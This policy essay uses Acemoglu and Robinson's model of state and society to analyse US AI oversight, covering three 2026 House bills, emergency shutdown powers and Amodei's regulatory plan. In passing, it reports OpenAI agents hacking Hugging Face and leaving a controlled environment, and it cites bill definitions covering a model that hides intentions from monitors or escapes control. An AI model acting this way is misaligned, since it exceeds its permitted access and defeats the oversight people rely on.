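When a developer keeps a regulator weak, the public fares worse than it does under the weak states in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Their example is Montenegro, where clans revolted in 1853 against a prince who tried to tax them. The clans kept the state weak to preserve their own freedom, but the people who use the developer's AI models gain no such freedom.

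If the opponent is citizens' groups instead, the same regulator may look like country B's state, because these groups are too weak to see or reverse what it does. A regulator could therefore be both helpless against companies and unaccountable to the public. This combination resembles the strict paper type, and it can arise only because "society" has split into companies and citizens' groups.

Citizens' groups can partly make up for their weakness by getting help from more powerful institutions. A court can order a regulator to open its files, and a state attorney general can bring a case that no charity could afford. Companies sometimes help too, when they sue a regulator for withholding information from both them and the public.

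### Why a weak regulator can suit both sides

Acemoglu and Robinson's two reluctances explain part of what the model leaves out. Reluctance from the bottom is people's fear of creating a power they can't control. After the export ban on Anthropic's models in June 2026, every American developer has a concrete reason for this fear, as do the hospitals and software firms that depend on those models. They may prefer a tester with no powers to a regulator that could switch a model off overnight.

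Reluctance from the top comes from people in government who benefit from a weak regulator, such as a president who prefers to make deals case by case. Legislators can take credit for a safety law without paying for its enforcement or angering an industry that might fund their opponents. The two kinds of reluctance reinforce each other, because when companies oppose new powers for the regulator, politicians don't have to refuse those powers themselves.

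There is little direct evidence that such motives explain the weakness of the American testing centre, CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June the chairman of the House science committee, Brian Babin, also supported a larger budget but postponed the decision to avoid endangering the bill, according to Roll Call. A politician who wanted a weak centre might say the same things, so the funding Congress eventually provides will be better evidence.

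Companies also disagree about how strong a regulator they want. A large developer may welcome strict rules that its smaller rivals can't afford, or accept a federal regulator in return for a law that overrides state laws.

### Three bills in the House

Three bills would change federal oversight in different ways: the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

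| Bill | New power to compel | New capacity | New constraint | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | None | Some | Little | Approved by committee in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Broad | Unfunded | Strong against overreach | Sent to two committees in July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency orders | None | Moderate | Introduced in July |

None of the bills had become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

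The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISSI into law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The text that went to the committee authorises $20 million a year, twice what Congress provided for 2026. At the $250,000 per specialist assumed earlier, this would pay for 80 people, with nothing left for compute. The centre could hire at most 15 experts outside the normal pay rules. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, proposed $100 million a year and no limit on the number of these experts, then withdrew both amendments.

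The bill denies the centre any regulatory power, so it would stay among the capable bodies that can't compel anyone. Having to report to Congress each year on its budget and staffing gaps would constrain the centre a little, but its director could choose whether to publish evaluations. The centre would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer supplied, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These limits protect voluntary access, but they could prevent officials from acting on a dangerous flaw the centre had found. The law would expire after five years.

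The FRONTIER Act is the most ambitious of the three. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after its referral to committees that day. The bill would make large developers hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private verifiers, which would continuously assess the largest developers. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could sue to collect them.

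Its emergency powers address most of the complaints about the June ban. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

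No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. A future secretary might still get round this by presenting a ban as ordinary export control. The public would also have no similar right to challenge a secretary who did nothing.

The bill does much less for capacity. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. An earlier draft gave these duties to the existing testing centre, with $100 million a year for three years and special hiring powers. The introduced bill includes neither the money nor the hiring powers, and its registration fees cover only the cost of registration. Yet the office would have to write several major sets of rules within 180 days. Congress could still fund it through the yearly spending bills.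 Without that money, the office would begin as a Paper Leviathan in the loose sense.

The bill would also stop states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. If Congress passed the bill without the funding, it could weaken working state oversight and replace it with a federal office without the means to regulate.

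The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident such as a loss of control. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company with Alphabet's revenue takes in that much in about half an hour. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill days after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face.

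The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not respond for five days, the request would count as refused. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The department would have to report each order to Congress. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no expiry date for an order.

CISA, the depleted federal cybersecurity agency, would write the rules and check compliance, but the bill gives it no money for this. The bill's definition of an incident includes a model concealing an "intention" from a monitoring system, which officials could interpret very broadly, but excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Hugging Face hack was not an incident. The department could reply that the bill's definition of one common kind of test requires a "controlled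 environment", which the agents had left.

### Other proposals

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Three other senators were pursuing a shutdown bill, a safety bill, and a ban on superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

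The Center for American Progress focuses on constraint. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These checks would apply whatever legal authority the president used, which would close the export-control loophole in the FRONTIER Act.

Disclosure and judicial review would each let an outsider contest a ban. Congress's power to override one would be limited, because since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* it has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. If the president did so, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to cancel the ban. Congress would have more control if a ban lapsed after a few months unless Congress voted to extend it.

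Another reform could begin without Congress. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the secret threshold for powerful models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres check this work and that NIST publish the criteria for "trusted partners", who get early access to models. The research centres would add expertise and might catch mistakes. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, and the agencies would keep the final decision, so outsiders still could not reverse it.

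### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

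The plan would give the regulator a much larger mandate and, through the evaluators, much better access to models. The regulator could act before a model was finished, which most current oversight doesn't allow. The power to block training would need at least as many limits as the power to block a release, since outsiders would know even less about an unfinished model.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A serious argument supports the charge. Anthropic would understand the rules better than almost anyone, and it can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't. Evaluators who work in its offices every day might come to share its view of which risks matter.

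But the waiting period would mainly slow the leaders, because only they have much stronger models to use. The government could also use its blocking power against Anthropic. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their support makes it less likely that the idea favours Anthropic alone, but it doesn't rule out an arrangement that suits all the large developers.

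Whether the plan would lead to capture depends on details such as who pays and appoints the evaluators, and whether small developers are exempt. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Sacks's objection also applies to the current system of private deals between large companies and the White House.

### Capacity first or constraint first

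The case for building capacity first is that the dangers may arrive before a careful system of checks is ready. A regulator without engineers may ban a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and a court can do little unless someone has gathered evidence. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act stress this urgency. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said no law guarantees that companies can shut down a model that escapes human control.

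The case for securing constraints first is that officials rarely give power back. In 1653 Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, persuaded a representative assembly to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years. He collected the money himself and used it to start building a bureaucracy. He then taxed without consent and broke resistance by force, and by 1659 the assemblies had retreated to local matters. The grant had an end date, but the assemblies had become too weak to enforce it. An expiry date in an AI law could fail in the same way, particularly if the official who uses the power also decides whether to renew it, as in the FRONTIER Act.

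Acemoglu and Robinson reject a general rule they attribute to the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama, that a strong state should come first and democracy later. But their model doesn't support the opposite rule either. Suppose a reform adds 0.15 to the state's capacity. In country C, this narrows the gap to 0.30, and both sides then grow to the maximum. In country A, it widens the gap to 0.45, and both sides begin to shrink. A ends up like B, with a despotic state at 0.40 instead of an inclusive one at 1.

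Strengthening state and society equally doesn't always prevent despotism. If country B's state and society each gain 0.15, the gap between them stays at 0.45 and B still becomes despotic, only later. Adding 0.15 to society alone would put B in country A's position.

By this reasoning, federal control over AI model releases needs constraints first, because the Commerce Department can already withdraw a model and outsiders can hardly contest the decision. The EU's AI Office first needs the capacity to evaluate models, because courts can already overrule it and it has yet to complete an evaluation. Reforms that make officials look further ahead, such as multi-year budgets, might help in both cases, since patient players in the theoretical model end up with an inclusive state.

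The model doesn't show how urgent either reform is. Nobody can measure a real regulator's strength as 0.70, and a unit of time in the model could be a year or a decade. The model also leaves out catastrophes, so we can't use it to compare the harm from a year without competent testing with the harm from ten years of unchecked power. Someone who expects a disaster next year could therefore accept every equation and still want the engineers first.

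Unlike the players in the model, a legislature can write a power, its budget and its limits into the same law. Congress could restore the $100 million a year from the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act and require its own vote to renew an emergency order. It would then need enough technical staff of its own to judge whether to renew the order.
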